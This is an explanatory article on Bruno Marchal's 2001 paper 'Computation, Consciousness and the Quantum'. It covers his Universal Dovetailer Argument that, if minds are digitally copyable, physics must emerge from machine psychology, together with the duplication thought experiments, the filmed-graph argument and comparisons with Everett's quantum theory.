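# Bruno Marchal's "Computation, Consciousness and the Quantum" (2001)

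## What is the paper, and what does it assume?

"Computation, Consciousness and the Quantum" (2001) is a fifteen-page article by the Belgian logician Bruno Marchal. He argues that if a person could survive with a digital brain, the laws of physics must follow from what machines can expect to experience, and that these laws should look like quantum theory. Physics would then rest on a psychology of machines, the reverse of what most scientists would say.

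### Publication and background

The article appeared in the Italian journal *Teorie & Modelli* (new series, VI, 1, pp. 29-43), according to Marchal's own list of publications. M. Battacchi and V. Fano edited the special issue, which was on the history and problems of quantum interpretations of consciousness. Fano (2001), in *Quantum Interpretations of Consciousness. History and Problems*, describes all its papers as concerning the relevance of quantum mechanics for psychology. Some contributors try to interpret quantum mechanics through subjectivity, and others hope to explain consciousness with it. Marchal doesn't fit neatly into either group, since he starts from computing machines and expects to derive quantum theory from them.

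The argument was more than ten years old by 2001. Marchal (2023) tells its history in *The Amoeba's Secret*, the English translation of a memoir he finished in 2001. In January 1987 he joined IRIDIA, an institute for artificial intelligence research at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, and told its director, Philippe Smets, that he had a result "either false or truly revolutionary": if we are machines, there cannot be a universe, and the appearance of one must be explained from the possible computations of possible machines. Paul Gochet, a professor of logic at Liège, urged him to send a paper to a congress in Toulouse, and it was published in 1988. Marchal also dates his argument against tying consciousness to a computer's physical activity to 1988. The philosopher Tim Maudlin reached the same conclusion independently in 1989.

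Marchal then wrote a very long text in French, "Conscience et Mécanisme", completing some 300 pages between 1989 and 1992 and reaching 750 by the end of 1994. His publications page lists it under 1994, but in a mailing-list message, *Conscience et Mecanisme*, Marchal (2004) calls it the 1995 Brussels thesis and says that nobody ever defended or attacked it. He defended a different thesis at Lille in 1998, which by his account concisely presents the last two sections of the longer text.

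On 31 January 2000, Marchal posted the argument in English to the Everything list, a forum for people interested in theories in which all possible universes exist. His post, *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)* (Marchal, 2000), presents the argument in fifteen steps, with minor corrections to a version he had sent to the list some weeks earlier. By October, members of the list were also reading a version of the article, since Ruhl (2000), in *Re: Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, answers a message that quotes a sentence from it.

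### What "comp" means

Wei Dai, who had founded the list, found the vocabulary difficult and suggested in November 2001 that Marchal define his terms in future papers. He thought Marchal meant a very specific kind of "computationalism". For comparison, he quoted an ordinary glossary entry, which defined it as the view that the operation of the mind can be explained entirely by the formal or functional properties of a computational system. He also advised Marchal to have a local colleague review his papers before publishing them. Marchal (2001), in *Re: Marchal's CC&Q paper*, replied that the article did define the term, but in a footnote, which he now saw was a bad idea. He said a colleague had reviewed the printed version, but admitted that nobody had reviewed the one on his web page.

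Dai had a point. A reader who brings the glossary meaning to the article will miss most of what drives the argument. Marchal gives fuller definitions in the January 2000 post and in a later conference paper, Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*. In both, "comp" is short for several assumptions taken together, and the post has a formula for them:

COMP = ∃n SURV-SUBST(n) + CT + AR

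"Computation, Consciousness and the Quantum" assumes that there is some level of detail, n, at which a person survives having their brain replaced by a digital copy. It also assumes Church's thesis (CT) and arithmetical realism (AR).

Jean-Paul Delahaye, a computer scientist at Lille, made a story of the survival assumption in Pour la Science (1998). It is 2098, and a Monsieur Martin has an artificial kidney, lung, heart, arms and legs. Only his brain is still biological. When that seems to be failing as well, his doctor measures its state, reprograms it neuron by neuron in a computer small enough to fit his skull, and makes the exchange. Monsieur Martin wakes two hours later, notices no major change and goes home to his family. (Then the hospital finds that the old brain was healthy all along, and the doctor puts it into a duplicate body, which also goes home.)

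The description has to be detailed enough for this to work. Marchal illustrates the point in the memoir with books. Replacing chapter 4 of *In Search of Lost Time* with chapter 4 of *Alice in Wonderland* would spoil Proust's novel, but replacing each letter of the chapter with the same letter would leave the novel unchanged. The substitution level is the level of detail at which a copy preserves the person's experience, and comp includes the claim that such a level exists.

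The assumption does not specify where the level lies. Copying neurons might be enough, or it might take molecules or something much smaller. The part that needs copying may even extend beyond the skull. In the January 2000 post, Marchal uses "generalised brain" to mean whatever portion of the universe is needed to reproduce someone's consciousness, which lets him avoid the philosophical dispute over whether minds depend on their surroundings. By 2004 he allowed that it could be the whole Milky Way. The assumption is also compatible with the brain being a quantum computer, because an ordinary digital machine can emulate one, however slowly.

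Marchal holds that nobody can know the right level, so the doctor has to bet. In a mailing-list thread titled *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, he called the definition "a sort of admission of ignorance" and said that comp itself entails the ignorance. His correspondent asked where to find the proof, not an informal description of it. The thought experiments don't require settling this, since they only suppose that the doctor has bet correctly.

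In the 2000 text, the patient has to survive. The 2004 text adds that the patient must be unaware of any change in experience. This is a stronger condition, since people survive strokes that change their experience a good deal.

Church's thesis comes from mathematics and by itself has no bearing on minds. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proposed exact definitions of what one can calculate by following rules, without insight or ingenuity. The two definitions looked very different but turned out to cover the same set of functions. The thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* formulates it, is that this set contains every function that such rule-following can compute. Marchal's 2004 version is that all universal digital machines can imitate one another exactly, if we ignore how long they take. A phone can run the programs of a 1980s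 home computer, and the home computer, with enough extra memory, could run the phone's, though very slowly.

The logician Stephen Kleene did not believe this at first, and his attempt to refute it, which Marchal retells in the memoir, shows how much the thesis claims. Suppose that Church's system defines every computable function, and let a machine list them: f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Now define a new function:

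g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

It looks easy to compute g(n) by finding the nth function in the list, applying it to n and adding 1. So g must be in the list too, at some position k, which means g(k) = fₖ(k). But by definition g(k) is also fₖ(k) + 1, which would mean 0 = 1, so Church's system seems to have missed a function.

This doesn't refute Church's thesis, because the list also contains programs that never finish on some inputs. When g is applied to its own number k, the computation runs forever, so there is no value to subtract and no contradiction. Kleene had instead shown that no machine can list exactly those functions that give an answer for every input. Marchal needs the thesis because a later step of his argument uses the Universal Dovetailer, a program that runs all programs, and without Church's thesis "all" might leave out some kind of digital machine.

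Arithmetical realism is the assumption that statements about whole numbers are true or false whatever anyone thinks and whatever the physical universe is like. Marchal (2018), writing to the list many years later, jokes that an arithmetical realist is someone who does not take the children out of school on hearing that they have learned there is no largest prime. He gives the example 3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³, where both sides equalled 216 before anybody added them up. Statements that nobody may be able to check are also true or false, such as the statement that a certain program will eventually stop on a certain input. An intuitionist, who wants a proof before calling a mathematical statement true or false, would object, and so would an ultrafinitist, who doubts that extremely large numbers exist. Marchal says that he listed realism separately in case a member of his thesis jury held such views.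 He has since dropped it from the definition as redundant because, he argues, Church's thesis makes no sense without it.

Marchal relies heavily on this harmless-sounding assumption, which in 2004 he carefully separates from the much stronger claim that only numbers exist. In *Re: on simply being an SAS (and UDA)* (2000), he writes that arithmetical realism makes all the steps of the program that runs all programs exist independently of him. It seems possible to accept that there is a fact about whether some program halts without accepting that the program is, in any sense, running. Anyone inclined to resist Marchal's conclusion might do well to examine this assumption first. Delahaye raised the same possibility, writing that many people who find the conclusion implausible give up mechanism, but that perhaps they should give up arithmetical realism instead.

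The argument also makes an assumption outside the formula, that the reader has enough folk psychology to know what "survive" means. When Marchal gave the argument as a talk, he used to ask the audience for permission to drop a pencil on the desk, drop it, and then ask whether they thought they had survived. He went on to ask about artificial hearts and, by stages, artificial brains, and he uses "computationalist" to mean someone who keeps answering yes.

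### A hypothesis without a defence

Dai's glossary entry, by contrast, is about how to explain the mind. Someone could accept all of it and still refuse Monsieur Martin's operation because they think the computer in the skull would be another person with the same memories. Comp is a claim about what would happen to *me*, so it rules out that reason for refusing. In his reply to Dai, Marchal wondered about renaming it "icomp", for "indexical" comp (philosophers call words like "I" and "here" indexical). Russell Standish, another member of the list, also had trouble with the term, and took it to mean only brain replacement until Marchal corrected him in January 2000. Delahaye's summary of the premises lists functionalism, the view that a mind stays the same when functional equivalents replace its parts, where Marchal has Church's thesis.

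Marchal does not argue that comp is true. He says in the memoir that he will not defend it and will keep his own philosophical opinions private. He thinks this attitude is rather original, since nearly everyone who has written about mechanism since Descartes has argued for or against it. Marchal's 2004 paper treats comp as a working hypothesis whose consequences might prove contradictory. He says a contradiction would refute comp, but that mere weirdness must not be mistaken for one.

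The whole argument is a conditional, so a reader can use it to argue either for the conclusion or against comp. Marchal says in the January 2000 post that anyone who finds the conclusion absurd is free to take the proof as a refutation of comp. In the introduction to the memoir, he promises to keep silent about his opinions, but he also calls mechanism "plausible" because he thinks its consequences throw light on problems in the interpretation of quantum physics. One can accept the conditional without accepting this separate argument for mechanism.

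Marchal maintains that neither the operation nor any similar experience can prove comp, and Monsieur Martin's case suggests why. He wakes up and reports that he feels fine, but a different person with his memories would report the same.

### The two diaries

The article's thought experiments depend on distinguishing the first-person view from the third-person view. The experimenter keeps a diary and carries it into the copying machine, which copies them both. The first-person view is what the diary contains, and the third-person view is what an outside observer reports. Marchal quoted the passage on this distinction to the list in June 2004, from the file on his web page, and King (2004), in *duplicatability or copying is problematic*, reproduces it in full. The printed text may differ in wording, given what Marchal had told Dai about the two versions.

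The man in the example believes in computationalism. A machine in Brussels scans and destroys him, and other machines rebuild him in Washington and in Moscow. If asked beforehand where he will be afterwards, he can correctly answer "in Washington and Moscow", because an observer who could see both cities would report the same. The article's next, more careful question is what he will write in his diary. Neither copy will write that he feels himself to be in both places at once. The man who steps out in Moscow knows Moscow at first hand, but he knows about his double in Washington only intellectually, much as he might know about a stranger there. The answer to this question is therefore "Washington or Moscow".

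The two views can also differ when there is only one copy. In Marchal's 2004 paper, a machine scans a traveller in Brussels, and another rebuilds him in Helsinki a year later. If the cabin has no windows and he gets no other clue, he cannot record the delay in his diary, but the observer will record it in theirs.

Because both views are texts, Marchal can distinguish them without a theory of consciousness. But a diary shows only what a person would write. To infer what the person will feel, Marchal needs the survival assumption and some of the folk psychology about pencils. Given these assumptions, the man in Brussels knows that his diary will name one city but cannot work out which. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy, and it arises even though an observer could predict everything the machines will do.

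## How does the argument get from copying a person to physics?

In the 2001 article, the traveller from Brussels cannot predict whether he will write Washington or Moscow in his diary. Marchal numbers the steps from there to physics in two other texts, listing fifteen in a January 2000 post and eight in a 2004 paper. Both versions include delays, virtual copies, the Universal Dovetailer and a falling pen. He calls the series the Universal Dovetailer Argument, or UDA, and told Dai in November 2001 that it needs only a passive knowledge of Church's thesis.

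### One traveller, two copies

The argument begins with the brain operation carried out at a distance, as in the 2004 paper's example of a trip from Brussels to Helsinki. Comp puts no limit on the distance, so if the traveller can survive when the doctor builds the new brain in the next room, he can also survive when someone builds it in Finland.

Marchal's 2000 post extends the argument from one copy to two with a thought experiment. Someone teleports from the centre of a galaxy to its edge, and a star explodes at the opposite edge. The explosion makes no difference to whether the traveller survives. Marchal then replaces it with a second reconstruction of the traveller, from a signal sent the other way. If events that far away can't affect the traveller's survival, the second reconstruction can't either, so the traveller survives at both edges. But it does affect what the traveller should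 expect, since they may now find themselves at either edge.

Stephen Paul King objected to the copying because quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to duplicate an unknown quantum state, and he asked whether the thesis could survive without duplication. In a note to the 2004 paper, Marchal answers that the machines copy the description of a digital machine's state, which quantum mechanics permits. His answer seems right for someone who already has a digital brain. It wouldn't help with the first scan if the substitution level turned out to be the quantum state, but the later steps don't need a scanner.

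### Ten duplications

In the 2004 paper, Marchal assigns a probability of 1/2 to each city because one could swap Washington and Moscow without the traveller noticing any change. He also says that bets and repeated trials support this probability.

For example, suppose that every copy returns to Brussels and goes through the machine again, for ten duplications in a row. There are now 2¹⁰ = 1,024 diaries, each with a different list of ten cities. Washington appears exactly five times in 252 of them, four to six times in 672, and all ten times in only one. Most of the diarists would conclude from their records that the machine had been tossing a fair coin.

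This makes 1/2 a natural choice but doesn't prove it, because counting diaries assumes that each has the same weight. Someone who assigned 9/10 to Washington would accept the same 1,024 diaries but give the one with ten Washingtons about 35% of the total weight (0.9¹⁰), and nothing in the diaries could refute them. The case for 1/2 must therefore depend mostly on the symmetry between the cities. Marchal says that he uses 1/2 to simplify the presentation, and that at this stage the number could equally be a degree of credibility.

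Marchal also considers duplicating a whole population. The people who arrive together in Moscow can compare diaries and settle their bets, so the uncertainty looks objective to them, though an outside observer could have predicted everything that happened.

### Which "you"?

John Clark, a member of the Everything list, refused to follow the argument past the duplication step. When Resch (2013) tried to persuade him in *For John Clark*, Clark restated his objection that Marchal asks what "you" will see after the duplication, when the word could refer to either of two people. Clark said that when he asked which of them Marchal meant, Marchal replied that he could no more answer than square a circle. Clark thought it foolish to demand a prediction about someone the questioner couldn't identify. He readily admitted that John Clark doesn't know what John Clark will see next, but said that this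 is true in classical physics too.

Resch replied that ordinary uncertainty is different. If a computer were about to split a conscious program into two diverging copies, the program could know everything about the computer and still be unable to predict which branch it would experience. Another member, Quentin Anciaux, accused Clark of inconsistency for not asking who "you" was in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where an observer who measures a particle's spin also has two successors. The charge may be fair, but one can avoid it by asking that question in both cases.

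Chris Peck argued that, because the person who enters the machine is assumed to survive as each copy, he should be certain of seeing Washington and certain of seeing Moscow, though not both at once. He cited a paper by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who says that an observer measuring a spin likewise knows she will see each result, so she has nothing to be uncertain about. Resch asked whether Peck could distinguish a machine that sent him to both cities from one that picked a city at random, since his diary would look the same either way.

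In a more extreme thought experiment, Marchal puts Peck in front of a screen with 161.8 million pixels, each either black or white. Twenty-four times a second for an hour and a half, he multiplies Peck into enough copies for each possible picture to be seen by at least one of them. Between them, the copies see every possible black-and-white film. By Peck's rule, he should be certain of seeing each one, including *Casablanca*, but almost all of his copies will see only static.

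Peck's position is hard to refute because he agrees with Marchal about the contents of every diary, but it doesn't much help someone decide what to prepare for. The later steps need a way to weigh the successors, and one can want that without believing in a hidden fact about which successor is really oneself. Marchal also has more support here than the thread might suggest. Resch (2019), in *Sean Carroll gets past "Step 3" of the UDA*, reported that the physicists Max Tegmark and Sean Carroll both think duplication would make a person's own future experience unpredictable.

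### What the traveller cannot notice

The next few steps change the setup in ways that the traveller can't detect. In the first, he is rebuilt in Washington at once, but in Moscow only after his description has been kept on file for a year. Marchal argues that because the traveller can't notice the delay, he must give the same odds as before, whatever they were. The argument depends more on the odds staying the same than on their being 1/2.

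Marchal next considers a machine in Brussels that scans a man without destroying him, while another builds a copy in Amsterdam. He treats the man who stays behind as if someone had rebuilt him in Brussels with no delay. It follows that a person who has only been scanned has an even chance of finding himself in Amsterdam. Marchal admits that this is counterintuitive and notes that it contradicts a physical version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that a person survives as their closest continuer, which would favour the man still in Brussels. Someone who held that view could enter the machine certain of staying put. His copy in Amsterdam would know that the prediction was wrong but would never convince the original.

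The last change replaces the cities with simulations. Marchal presents this as the old argument that we can't tell waking from dreaming, with video games in place of dreams. A simulated Moscow only has to be detailed enough to fool the traveller for a while, and a more detailed one will fool him for longer. So the odds shouldn't depend on whether the reconstruction is physical or virtual.

Marchal himself noticed a problem with this reasoning. Suppose the traveller wakes in ten virtual environments, one of Washington and nine of Moscow, and the nine are identical in every detail. Counting copies gives Moscow nine chances in ten. But he can't notice how many identical Moscows there are, so by the principle behind all the earlier steps the odds should still be even. In the 2000 post, Marchal calls this an apparent weakness. He thinks the argument survives it, but that it leaves little hope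 of finding the probabilities by intuition. He can't just accept the even odds, because the same rule, applied to every momentary state of a brain, would imply that all experience dissolves into noise. He therefore proposes to put the weights on whole histories. That may be the right repair, but he still has to explain which unnoticeable differences matter.

### A program that runs every program

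The argument has so far needed somebody to build the copying machines, but the Universal Dovetailer makes them unnecessary. Marchal described it to the list as a program without data that generates and executes all computations, a little piece at a time.

It has to run the programs in pieces because some never stop. If it ran them one after another and the third never stopped, the fourth would never run. It can't exclude such programs beforehand either, because no general test identifies them. With such a test, a machine could compute Kleene's function g for every n, giving 0 whenever the nth program never stops, and this would bring back the contradiction that Church's thesis escaped.

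The dovetailer therefore switches between programs. In one possible schedule, round 1 runs the first program on the first input for one step, round 2 runs the first two programs on the first two inputs for two steps each, and so on. The dovetailer eventually runs every step of every program, whether or not the program stops.

If comp is true, a digital machine can go through the states of a person's brain, so the dovetailer will produce those states too, along with simulations of all sorts of surroundings. In the 2004 paper, Marchal says it does so infinitely often and leaves the reader to work out why. One reason is that every program has infinitely many versions that contain extra, useless instructions but compute the same thing. The dovetailer also resolves King's worry about scanning, because it generates every description without copying anyone.

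### Dropping a pen

Now suppose the universe expands forever and somewhere in it a computer is running the dovetailer. Someone is about to let go of a pen. What should they expect to see?

The dovetailer reaches the state of the person's brain, S, again and again, and computes all sorts of continuations from it. In some the pen falls, and in others it might hang in the air. By the earlier steps, each continuation counts as a reconstruction of the person, even though it is virtual and even if the dovetailer takes a trillion years to reach it. So the person with the pen is in the same position as the traveller in Brussels, but with infinitely many destinations. Marchal concludes that to predict what will happen, the person must take into account all the computational histories that pass through S.

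The gravity in the room, our usual reason for predicting that the pen will fall, acts on only one of the infinitely many continuations. So the person can rely on seeing the pen fall only if the computations in which it falls carry most of the weight among all those that go through S. Marchal calls the rule that assigns these weights a measure, and he says that physics must consist of it. In this reversal, physics becomes a branch of the psychology of machines.

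The argument would still apply if the brain were more complicated than neurons. In the 2000 post, Marchal first assumes, for simplicity, that the part to copy is the biological brain in the skull, but he drops that assumption at this step. If comp is true, the dovetailer would generate S even if S had to include the quantum state of the whole universe.

Marchal writes that the argument shows only that we must extract the laws of physics from this uncertainty, not exactly which computations to include or how to calculate the result. We also can't just count cases, as we could with the 1,024 diaries, because the falling pens and the floating pens may both be infinite in number. Marchal does claim that comp would be false if the physics obtained this way differed from the physics we observe.

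### What if the universe is too small?

The universe may have no room for a dovetailer. A materialist could then accept everything so far and say that the other continuations never happen, so the pen falls because of gravity after all. Marchal calls this reply ad hoc and "disgraceful", but concedes that it is logically open.

One answer in the 2000 post is Occam's razor. Marchal says that a real universe is redundant once we can explain why machines in arithmetic would be right to believe in physical laws. But the razor is a way to choose between explanations that work, and the example of the dropped pen only shows where Marchal's explanation would have to come from.

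His other answer is the filmed-graph argument (he calls it the "movie graph" in English), the 1988 argument against tying consciousness to a computer's physical activity. In *MGA 2*, Marchal (2008) tells it with a character called Alice, whose artificial brain consists of logic gates. She dreams that she is talking to a caterpillar on a mushroom. He chooses a dream because a dreaming brain needs almost no input and gives no output. The gates' positions don't affect the computation, so he flattens the brain into a sheet between two panes of glass and uses laser beams for wires. Anyone who believes both that Alice is a machine and that her consciousness depends on physical activity should agree that she is conscious while the beams run through the dream. A camera films the whole process.

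Later, some of the gates break. A projector throws the film onto the glass, so that light still appears wherever the broken gates would have sent it. In an earlier version of the story, rays from a cosmic explosion did this by luck. If one gate fails but the rest of the brain receives the signals it would have received, it seems that Alice should go on dreaming. But the same reasoning applies to each further gate, until every gate is broken and a film of a brain is playing on the glass. Marchal asks whether consciousness arises from the projection of the film.

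Brent Meeker, replying to Marchal, thought the film was conscious, more or less, because it had copied a pattern that got its meaning from Alice's life. Kory Heath found it hard to believe that a playback could be conscious, but was troubled by cases that mix computation and playback. He imagined creatures in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and asked whether a creature would be conscious if a computer worked out half the cells in its brain and looked up the other half in a recording. Stathis Papaioannou asked what contradiction would follow from saying that even a complete recording was conscious. Some readers evidently don't find a conscious film absurd, and Marchal's argument doesn't work on them.

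Another, more technical reply is that the film isn't a computation at all, because a working brain would have reacted differently if something had disturbed the dream, while the film would have carried on regardless. Maudlin's 1989 paper, "Computation and Consciousness", addresses this. As Marchal summarises it, one can modify a machine so that almost nothing physical happens in it during one particular computation. The modified machine is correct only by accident, since it would fail if its surroundings were slightly different. Maudlin then adds devices that would step in if the surroundings were different but do nothing during the actual computation. The machine would now respond correctly to any change, yet its physical activity during the experience can be as low as we like, or zero for a dream.

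Maudlin and Marchal agree that comp and materialism are incompatible. Maudlin tries to modify comp to keep materialism, whereas Marchal takes comp as his hypothesis and modifies materialism. In Marchal's view, a pain belongs to a type of computation, not to an event in any particular machine.

Hal Finney, another member of the list, suggested that the altered machine might be performing a different computation that is also conscious, which would block the argument. Marchal replied by asking whether the content of the experience would differ or only its intensity. A materialist could also say that consciousness depends on how a machine is built, including what its idle parts would do in other circumstances, and not just on which parts move. Maudlin's idle devices would then matter, so Marchal has to rule out this view for his argument to succeed.

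If he can, materialists can't escape the argument by supposing that the universe is too small to run the whole dovetailer. The computations don't have to run on anything physical, because under arithmetical realism every step of the dovetailer already exists, and the person with the pen has to take all of them into account. Serge Grigorieff, in his 1998 report on Marchal's Lille thesis, remarked that this step needed further development.

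Marchal later told Rudnyi (2017, *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness*) that one could skip the filmed graph by never assuming a primary physical universe. It would then be enough to show that arithmetic implements all computations, which he says follows from standard textbooks. He compared those who still insist on a small universe to creationists who accept the evidence for evolution but say that God was needed to make it possible. This version of the argument is shorter, but it requires materialists to give up at the start the primary physical universe they were defending.

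## Why would the world that a machine observes look quantum?

If physics consists of weights on the computations that continue a person's present state, it isn't obvious why the world should look quantum. The weights might have led to Newton's physics, or to no stable physics at all. Marchal expects quantum theory because one version of it already puts every observer in the position of the traveller from Brussels.

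### Everett's observers

Quantum physicists describe a particle with a wave function, which can combine states that would normally exclude each other, such as spin up and spin down, in a superposition. While nobody measures the particle, its wave function changes deterministically, according to the Schrödinger equation. But anyone who measures the spin finds either up or down. Textbooks therefore add the rule that a measurement makes the wave function collapse at random to one of the possible results.

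In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed doing without the collapse. He treated the observer as one more physical system that obeys the same equation as the particle. Suppose an observer with a blank notebook measures a particle in an equal superposition of up and down. Leaving out a numerical factor, the Schrödinger equation turns

(up + down) × (blank notebook)

into

(up × notebook reading "up") + (down × notebook reading "down")

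Each half contains an observer who has seen one definite result. Nothing random has happened to the whole, but neither observer could have predicted what they would write. On the many-worlds view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, every result with a non-zero probability occurs, each in a different world, which removes both randomness and action at a distance from physics. Some philosophers, such as Simon Saunders, read Everett relationally instead, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* also covers these readings. Marchal's comparison requires only what the observers write in their notebooks.

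The records of Everett's observer are much like the diaries from Washington and Moscow. In a note to his 2004 paper, Marchal says that if this observer is a machine obeying the ordinary laws of physics, quantum indeterminacy is a particular case of first-person indeterminacy. He distinguishes both from chaos, where predictions fail because we don't know the starting conditions precisely enough.

Everett's theory fits with the idea that a mind is a computation. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson reports a suggestion by Everett's biographer, Peter Byrne, about why physicists like Bohr dismissed the theory. Byrne thought that one can't accept Everett without first accepting that a mind is just some particular computational process.

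But the "particular case" starts from quantum theory. Given Everett's equation, observers split, so they share the traveller's uncertainty. For the reversal, Marchal must instead derive the equation from computations. The uncertainty alone isn't enough for that, because the copying machine in Brussels would produce the same uncertainty in a world without quantum mechanics.

### Many histories at once

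The substitution level suggests a closer likeness to quantum mechanics. A person's state S includes details only down to that level. Two programs can pass through S but differ in finer details, such as the position of one atom in the wall. By the argument about the dropped pen, the person can't say that they are in one of these computations and not the other. If they examine the wall closely enough, their diaries in the two computations will diverge. So someone who looks below the substitution level should find matter behaving as if it had several histories at once.

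This resembles quantum mechanics, but it leaves out interference. In a quantum experiment, the alternative histories affect each other's chances and can cancel, so a particle never arrives somewhere it could have reached by either of two routes. A list of possibilities that the observer hasn't yet distinguished doesn't include such effects.

There are also far more histories than in the usual picture of Everett's theory. In January 2001, Marchal told the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that comp multiplies us at each instant by the number of points on a line, an infinity larger than that of the whole numbers, and not just by 10¹⁰⁰. Schmidhuber had called this idea nonsense because the dovetailer's outputs and steps are countable.

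Marchal answered with a simple program that prints 0 and 1, then 00, 01, 10 and 11, then every string of three digits, and so on. The list is finite at every stage, yet the program eventually prints every beginning of any infinite sequence of digits. An outside observer can therefore count everything the dovetailer has done so far. A person inside can't notice how long the program takes to reach their next state, so they have to consider the whole endless run, which contains too many infinite histories to count. Marchal agreed that this was weird, but said he found Richard Feynman's version of quantum mechanics weirder.

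The likeness is weakest for non-locality. When physicists measure two entangled particles far apart, the results can be more strongly correlated than any local common cause would permit. In 1964 John Bell derived limits on such correlations, now known as Bell's inequalities, and experiments violate them. Comp is also non-local in one sense, because a reconstruction at the far edge of a galaxy changes what the traveller should expect, although no signal from it reaches the near edge. But Bell's inequalities apply to correlations between two people's records, not to one person's expectations. In his 2004 paper, Marchal leaves open whether his arithmetical version violates them.

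Bell's result is compatible with comp. Two computers that can't communicate couldn't reproduce the correlations, but a single computer simulating both particles can, and the dovetailer runs every such simulation.

### Unequal chances

The traveller's cities were equally likely, but the results of a quantum measurement often aren't. Suppose, in an example that isn't Marchal's, that a physicist prepares a particle so that a measurement has a 1/3 chance of giving "up" and a 2/3 chance of giving "down". In quantum theory, each part of a superposition has an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the chance of that result (the Born rule). Here the amplitudes could be √(1/3) and √(2/3). But there are still only two notebooks, because there are only two results.

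If the physicist does this 300 times, someone who gives every possible notebook the same weight should expect about 150 ups, but the physicist will find about 100. Fewer than one in a hundred million of the 2³⁰⁰ possible notebooks contain 100 ups or fewer, so equal weighting would make an ordinary laboratory record extremely improbable.

Trying to fix this with an extra copy, so that each measurement produces one observer who sees up and two who see down, would bring back the problem of the nine identical Moscows. No finite number of copies could produce a chance of 1/√2. Marchal instead needs infinitely many histories and a measure on them, which in this example must give two thirds of the weight to histories in which the observer sees down.

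Everett's followers also have to justify the Born rule, but their theory includes amplitudes from the start, whereas Marchal has to find an equivalent in programs alone.

In 2004 he offers an outline. He says one can argue that finite computations have zero weight, so the measure has to apply to complete, infinite histories. The measure also requires a rule for when two computations count as the same, which he describes as "rather hard to define". He doesn't try to define it there, because he expects to get further by asking what a machine can prove about its own continuations. In the 2001 message to Schmidhuber, he wrote more bluntly that he was "at a billion miles" from isolating the right measure, if it exists.

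### White rabbits

Members of the Everything list call a wildly disorderly experience a "white rabbit", after the one in *Alice in Wonderland*. The dovetailer seems to produce far too many of them. Suppose a program simulates a brain and reads what the eyes see from its input. The dovetailer runs this program on every possible input. Even if the eyes saw only 100 black-or-white dots, there would be about 10³⁰ possible next pictures, and in nearly all of them the room with the pen would turn into static.

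Marchal hopes that quantum theory shows how to solve this problem. Feynman found that you can calculate where a particle will go by adding contributions from every path it could take, including absurd ones. Each contribution is like an arrow of fixed length whose direction depends on the path. Among the absurd paths, neighbouring arrows point in different directions and cancel, while near the path that ordinary mechanics predicts, they line up. Marchal suggests that white rabbits likewise vanish "not because they are rare, but because they are terribly numerous", since the average rabbit meets a "minus white rabbit". He says that his paper (he doesn't specify which) gives a reason to expect that the solution could be a *quantum* universal dovetailer.

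The idea is appealing, but histories can cancel only if they have something like a direction. If every history has an ordinary positive weight, adding more disorderly histories makes disorder more likely. Marchal would need to show why computations should have anything like a direction. He can't simply choose the quantum dovetailer over the ordinary one, because he is trying to derive quantum theory. The ordinary dovetailer does run every simulation of a quantum computer, but it also runs all the disorderly histories.

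### Consciousness and the quantum brain

Comp implies that some machines are conscious, since Monsieur Martin is a conscious machine after his operation, but it provides no test for which others are. In 2004 Marchal defined machine psychology as what machines could correctly say about themselves and other machines, and he included computer science in it. In the January 2000 post, he said that matter will emerge from consciousness "in some sense". He thus uses computation to explain consciousness, and both to explain why the world looks quantum.

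The best-known quantum theories of consciousness start from quantum physics, whereas Marchal tries to derive it. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff think that proteins in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons, can be in superposition and carry out a quantum computation. They think a moment of consciousness occurs when the superposition collapses. Critics reply that such states wouldn't survive long enough in a warm brain. The physicist Henry Stapp also relies on collapse, and thinks that a person's conscious choices influence the brain through it.

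Marchal doubts that the brain is a quantum computer, but his argument doesn't depend on this. If microtubules turned out to perform quantum computation, the doctor would only have to copy the patient in finer detail. But Penrose also claims that human understanding involves something no computer can do. If that were true, it would undermine Marchal's argument, because no digital copy would work at any level.

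Penrose bases this claim on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent machine that proves theorems of arithmetic must leave some truths unproved. Marchal replies that, as far as he knows, no logician has accepted the argument. He says the theorem supports a more modest conclusion, that if we are consistent machines, we can't know which machines we are. This fits his account, in which patients already have to bet on their substitution level.

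Standish, who translated Marchal's memoir, writes in a 2024 thread (*Amoeba's Secret openly available under CC-BY license*) that either physics is arithmetic with true randomness built in or consciousness isn't computational. Penrose takes the second option.

### The shortest program

Schmidhuber also starts from a program that computes every possible universe, but he answers the white rabbit problem by giving more weight to universes with short descriptions. In the standard version of this idea, each program of length ℓ bits contributes a weight of 2^(−ℓ) to whatever it produces, so making a program ten bits longer divides its weight by 1,024. A world where pens fall only until next Tuesday is therefore less likely than one where they always fall, because its description must include the exception as well as the law.

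Wei Dai held a similar view, and in November 2001 Marchal objected to Dai's claim that quantum mechanics should be the shortest algorithm. Marchal thought Dai and Schmidhuber shared a mistaken assumption about minds and brains, and that Dai seemed to believe each mind corresponds to exactly one brain. On that assumption, an observer could ask which program contains them and bet on the shortest. Under comp, infinitely many programs contain the observer, and a short program for quantum mechanics is only one of them.

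Dai denied believing this. He had meant that the shortest algorithm was quantum mechanics *plus* a translation of its results into abstract descriptions of observers' momentary experiences. He accepted that many distinct brains could translate into the same description. Marchal was pleased with this answer, which removes his specific complaint but doesn't show that quantum mechanics plus a translator is shorter than the alternatives. That would be hard to check, since no general method can find the length of the shortest program for a given result.

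Dai also wondered whether the question mattered for decisions or was just a value judgement. Marchal replied that it would matter to someone choosing between digital prostheses made at different levels.

In *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, Nelson (2007) suggested that weighting by program length could explain why we shouldn't be extremely surprised to live in a lawful universe. Nelson combined this weighting with the assumption that one should reason as if one's present moment had been drawn at random from all observers' moments. Marchal said he wasn't convinced by that assumption. His own measure is relative, since it compares the continuations of a state the person is already in.

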